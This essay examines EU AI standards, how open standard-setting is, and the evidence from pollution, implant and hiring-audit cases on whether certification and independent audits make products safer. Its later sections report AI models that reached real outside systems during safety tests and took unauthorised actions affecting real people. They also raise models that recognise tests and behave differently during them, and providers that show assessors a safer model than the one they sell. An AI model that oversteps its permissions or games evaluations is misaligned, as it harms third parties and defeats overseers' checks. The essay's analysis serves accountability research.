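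The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission requests it, monitors the work and gives it legal effect by publishing a reference to it. If a German court and an Irish court read a clause of EN 18286 differently, the Court of Justice can decide which reading is correct.

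The second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), was about access to the standards. In 2018, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the copyright, and the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. If standards are part of the law, people need to be able to find out what they contain, and the court held that this public interest outweighed the commercial harm of disclosure.

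The judgment doesn't abolish copyright in standards or oblige anyone to put them online. The court also took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman notes in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to extend the rulings from finished standards to the people who write them. It complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025 and asked for four things:

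- public information on which organisation each expert works for
- a duty on consultants to name the clients they represent
- publication of minutes and working documents
- a better balance of interests on the committee.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her first letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted part of the sceptics' premise, writing that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how people design and use high-risk systems, as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the campaigners that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the court's rulings, which require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

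In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the results, but not for the technical content. It objected to treating JTC 21 like the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that sells AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise.

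This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but the four requests were for disclosure and balance. An engineer from Microsoft could publicly name her employer and keep drafting.

The Commission also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. On this view, the 2024 ruling doesn't apply to drafts or minutes, and the Commission must refuse to release them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

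The reply does correct the campaigners on one point. They had quoted the committee's code of conduct as forbidding members to reveal each other's identity or affiliation, but the full sentence applies when someone uses information that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Such a rule mainly lets people speak frankly in meetings, and it wouldn't prevent the standards bodies from publishing a list of members and their employers.

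Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them, and was working to involve more civil society groups. But she stressed that transparency matters in designing any measure that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

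Two days later the European Ombudsman publicised that request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission doesn't have to comply, because an Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding.

The decision weakens the claim that private bodies are writing EU law unchecked, because an independent official inspected the Commission's files and found that the checks were real. It does little to answer the complaint about openness. It also doesn't settle whether legislators should have given this work to a standards committee, because an inquiry into maladministration examines only whether the Commission did its own job properly.

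### Paying to read the rules

National standards bodies sell European standards. For a provider, the price of one document is small compared with the cost of following it, though the total is noticeable for a company that needs seven or eight. The price is a bigger obstacle for people who only want to check what a provider has to do, such as a rejected job applicant or a journalist.

The 2024 ruling had no practical effect on the AI Act's standards until October 2026, because the Commission hadn't cited any. Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, by its own reasoning it must disclose the text on request. The ruling won't cover the drafts on risk management, bias and human oversight until the Commission cites them.

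A company with a deadline will probably buy the standard rather than request it from an EU institution, because requests can be slow. Institutions normally have 15 working days to answer a request for documents and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. When the campaigners asked for JTC 21's agendas, minutes and affiliations in May 2025, they waited three and a half months to be told that the department concerned didn't hold them.

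Some standards also depend on others. CEN's draft on logging relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard. If the Commission cites the European standard, a reader may need both to understand what a provider must record. It's unclear whether the ruling covers an international standard that the Commission hasn't cited.

The standards bodies' best argument for charging is that sales pay for secretariats, editors and translators. If standards were free, the bodies would have to ask taxpayers for more money or raise membership fees, which would drive away the small firms and charities they're supposed to attract. This justifies charging for finished standards, unless governments are willing to replace the income. It may also justify keeping late drafts private, because a nearly final text competes with the one on sale. It doesn't justify withholding the names of the experts' employers, because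 publishing them wouldn't reduce sales.

The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) welcomed the proposal's publication on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes openness in computing. Legislators could use the new regulation to make committees publish each expert's employer and each consultant's client whenever they write a standard at the Commission's request. This would cost very little and would let outsiders check who is writing the standard. Deciding how much bias is acceptable would take a separate law, probably one for each use.

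## Does conforming to a standard make AI systems safer?

Even if a balanced committee writes a standard and gives it away for free, the standard might not protect anyone. People who say that a standard works may mean any of three things.

Suppose the CV-screening company adopts EN 18286 and the finished version of the risk management draft. At a minimum, this could change its paperwork, so that it now has a file on career breaks. An auditor can confirm this by reading the file. It could also change the company's conduct, if the company retrains its model because of what is in the file. But the company might have retrained the model anyway, so a researcher would have to compare it with similar companies that didn't adopt the standards. Adopting the standards could also reduce harm, if more qualified people with career breaks get interviews. To show that, the researcher would also need data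 on which applicants got interviews.

The comparison group matters because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. If certified companies sell safer products, that may be because they were already careful rather than because of the certification.

There is very little evidence on whether conforming to a standard makes AI systems safer. EN 18286 took legal effect only in October 2026, and nobody seems to have published a study comparing the products of companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

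Such a study is possible for hiring software. If the gap in shortlisting rates varies between products with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, researchers would need about 110 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of three points. For frontier models, it's nearly impossible. Suppose certification halved a developer's chance of a serious incident from 10% a year to 5%. Detecting this would take about 430 developer-years of data in each group, or 86 calendar years with five certified developers and five uncertified ones.

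### Certified factories

Other industries have decades of experience with management-system standards. ISO 14001, on environmental management, closely resembles ISO/IEC 42001. It requires a factory to set objectives, assign responsibilities and audit itself, but sets no limit on emissions. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared certified and uncertified facilities among more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution in the United States. The certified facilities reduced their emissions more, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's history of pollution and compliance.

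This is decent evidence that a process standard can affect results. However, the factories chose whether to seek certification, and a new manager who cared about pollution might have both sought the certificate and installed cleaner equipment. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem but not remove it.

In a 2010 study, David Levine and Michael Toffel examined the effects of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and wages grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. ISO 9001 is meant to help companies satisfy customers, so these results don't mean it failed, but they do suggest that good management in general doesn't improve safety much.

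Two years later, Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied California workplaces that the state had chosen at random for safety inspections. Injury claims fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with similar uninspected ones, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. These inspectors looked for hazards in the workplace itself and could fine the employer, whereas a certification auditor mainly checks a company's procedures and can only withhold a certificate.

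### The breast implants that passed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had the certificate it needed to sell breast implants in Europe. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone that wasn't approved for medical use. Several hundred thousand women received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands.

PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, inspected its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. It always gave advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors examined the quality system and the design documents but didn't test finished implants. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. Anyone who had compared PIP's purchases of approved silicone with its sales of implants would probably have noticed the fraud much earlier.

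One of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices, at least once every five years.

An AI provider could cheat in a similar way by giving the assessor a safer version of its model than the one it sells. The AI Act gives notified bodies access to the provider's premises and requires periodic audits, but its annex on these audits doesn't mention surprise visits. Logs that follow the draft standard would make this swap easier to detect.

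The PIP case shows that an auditor can follow the rules for years and still miss a fraud that affects nearly every product, though a single case can't show how often certification fails.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

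- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- other technicians repeated some of the measurements, also at random
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported unusually many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangements made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

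The plants' emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation relative to plants under the old system, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Changing how auditors worked had therefore changed their reports, the factories' conduct and the amount of pollution, which are all the effects that supporters of AI standards could hope for.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. An accurate report gave a factory a reason to clean up only because the regulator could act on it, for example by closing the factory.

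*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes a second Gujarat experiment, which increased the regulator's own inspections at a random group of plants. Those plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for violations, but no more likely to face costly penalties, and their average emissions didn't fall significantly. More inspections evidently do little if the worst offenders can expect the same penalties as before.

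Most AI audits resemble Gujarat's old system. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses the certification body and pays it. Most providers that need a notified body under the AI Act can also choose which one they use.

### New York's bias audits

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring decisions. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

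There was little early evidence of compliance. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit results from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided that its tool was exempt or didn't use one. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance".

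In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city agency responsible had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints and few proactive checks among the shortcomings. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so compliance may since have improved.

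Even if every audit were published, many questions would remain unanswered. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe problems they had when building software for these audits, including data reliability and the coverage of different groups.

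The CV company's software shows how an honest audit can miss a fault. New York's audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, not by career break. Suppose 30% of the qualified women and 10% of the qualified men had taken a long career break. At its original shortlisting rates (60% without a break, 42% with one), the software would shortlist 54.6% of the women and 58.2% of the men. The ratio is about 94%, far above four-fifths, so most readers would conclude that the software was fair. Even if the ratio had been 60%, Local Law 144 would have required the employer to publish it but not to stop using the tool.

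Nobody has shown that the law reduced discrimination. For most of the employers in the 2024 study, it hadn't even produced visible paperwork.

### A certified developer and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. These certificates usually last three years, so Anthropic presumably still held it in 2026, when its models entered outside systems during safety tests. It's less clear whether OpenAI held one when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

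Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in test environments built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left the models online, and they gained access to real companies' systems. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

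Anthropic's certified management system may have reduced its risk even though the company still had incidents. Nobody knows how many it would have had without the system, and a company can have a lower risk than its competitors and still have an accident.

The number of known incidents is also a misleading measure, because it depends on how hard a company looks for them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. After finding a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A developer that kept no transcripts would have had nothing to report. If better management leads to better records, certified companies could appear more dangerous than uncertified ones.

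The incidents show why a customer shouldn't treat the certificate as proof that a model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on suppliers, so an auditor might have asked how Anthropic supervised its evaluation partner. But the standard doesn't require anyone to check that a simulated network is cut off from the internet, or to measure what a model does when the network is connected.

A company can also know about a fault and still fail to contain it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had identified and recorded its risks might have been satisfied.

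Anthropic's first account was more favourable to itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that the company had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter. The change is a reason to have someone outside the company investigate, even when the company is fairly open about its mistakes.

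The incidents seem to have quickly changed how AI companies behave. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also slowed part of its training to improve safety.

### What METR could find

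One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Its eight main claims include that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably prevent most of the serious harm. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check that the company had carried out such an assessment and that managers had reviewed it, whereas METR asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

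Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Limited capabilities are a much less reassuring reason, because the next model will be more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

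None of this would appear on a certificate. The reviewers found it by reading the company's argument critically, with no access beyond the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but didn't.

On 15 October, six METR staff gained almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risk, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

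METR's greater access did not give the public more to read. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions meant readers had to trust METR's judgement where they would have preferred to check it.

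Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against trusting METR as a check on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic allows it. METR was willing to criticise Anthropic's report, which is evidence that it does not simply approve what it is shown, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

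Cotra, who works with METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the quality of their work. She also thinks developers' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should first produce better evidence about the risks. On this view, it's too early to certify frontier models.

### Which kind of audit the evidence favours

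The evidence is strongest for auditor independence. In Gujarat, a package of reforms that included randomly assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund made pollution audits far more honest. An auditor who needs a client's business next year has a motive to please it, whether the client makes dye or software. A regulator could copy the arrangement for AI hiring tools by collecting a fee from every provider and assigning auditors from an approved list.

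It could also copy the repeat measurements. If a second auditor reran a random tenth of fairness tests, an auditor who falsified 20 reports would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of having at least one retested. Retesting works for hiring software because both auditors can use the same job applications and should get nearly the same result.

Penalties also matter. Auditors' reports changed factories' behaviour where a regulator could punish polluters, while extra inspections without heavier penalties achieved little. METR can publish its doubts about Anthropic but can't delay a model. The EU's AI Office can order a model's withdrawal, so it could do more with a critical review than METR can.

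The evidence for deeper access comes from examples, not trials. Surprise visits and tests of finished implants would probably have exposed PIP, and METR's reviewers changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring after reading material the public couldn't see. Publication alone has the weakest support as a remedy. New York centred its law on it, but most employers in the 2024 study published nothing. Still, when an evaluator depends on a company's cooperation, publication may be the only way for outsiders to notice that the evaluator has become too friendly with the company.

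These findings carry over less well to frontier models. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and a reliable way to measure their emissions. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers and only a few organisations able to evaluate them, so assigning evaluators at random would do little to break up close relationships between the two. Having a second team rerun a test also won't correct the result if the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them.
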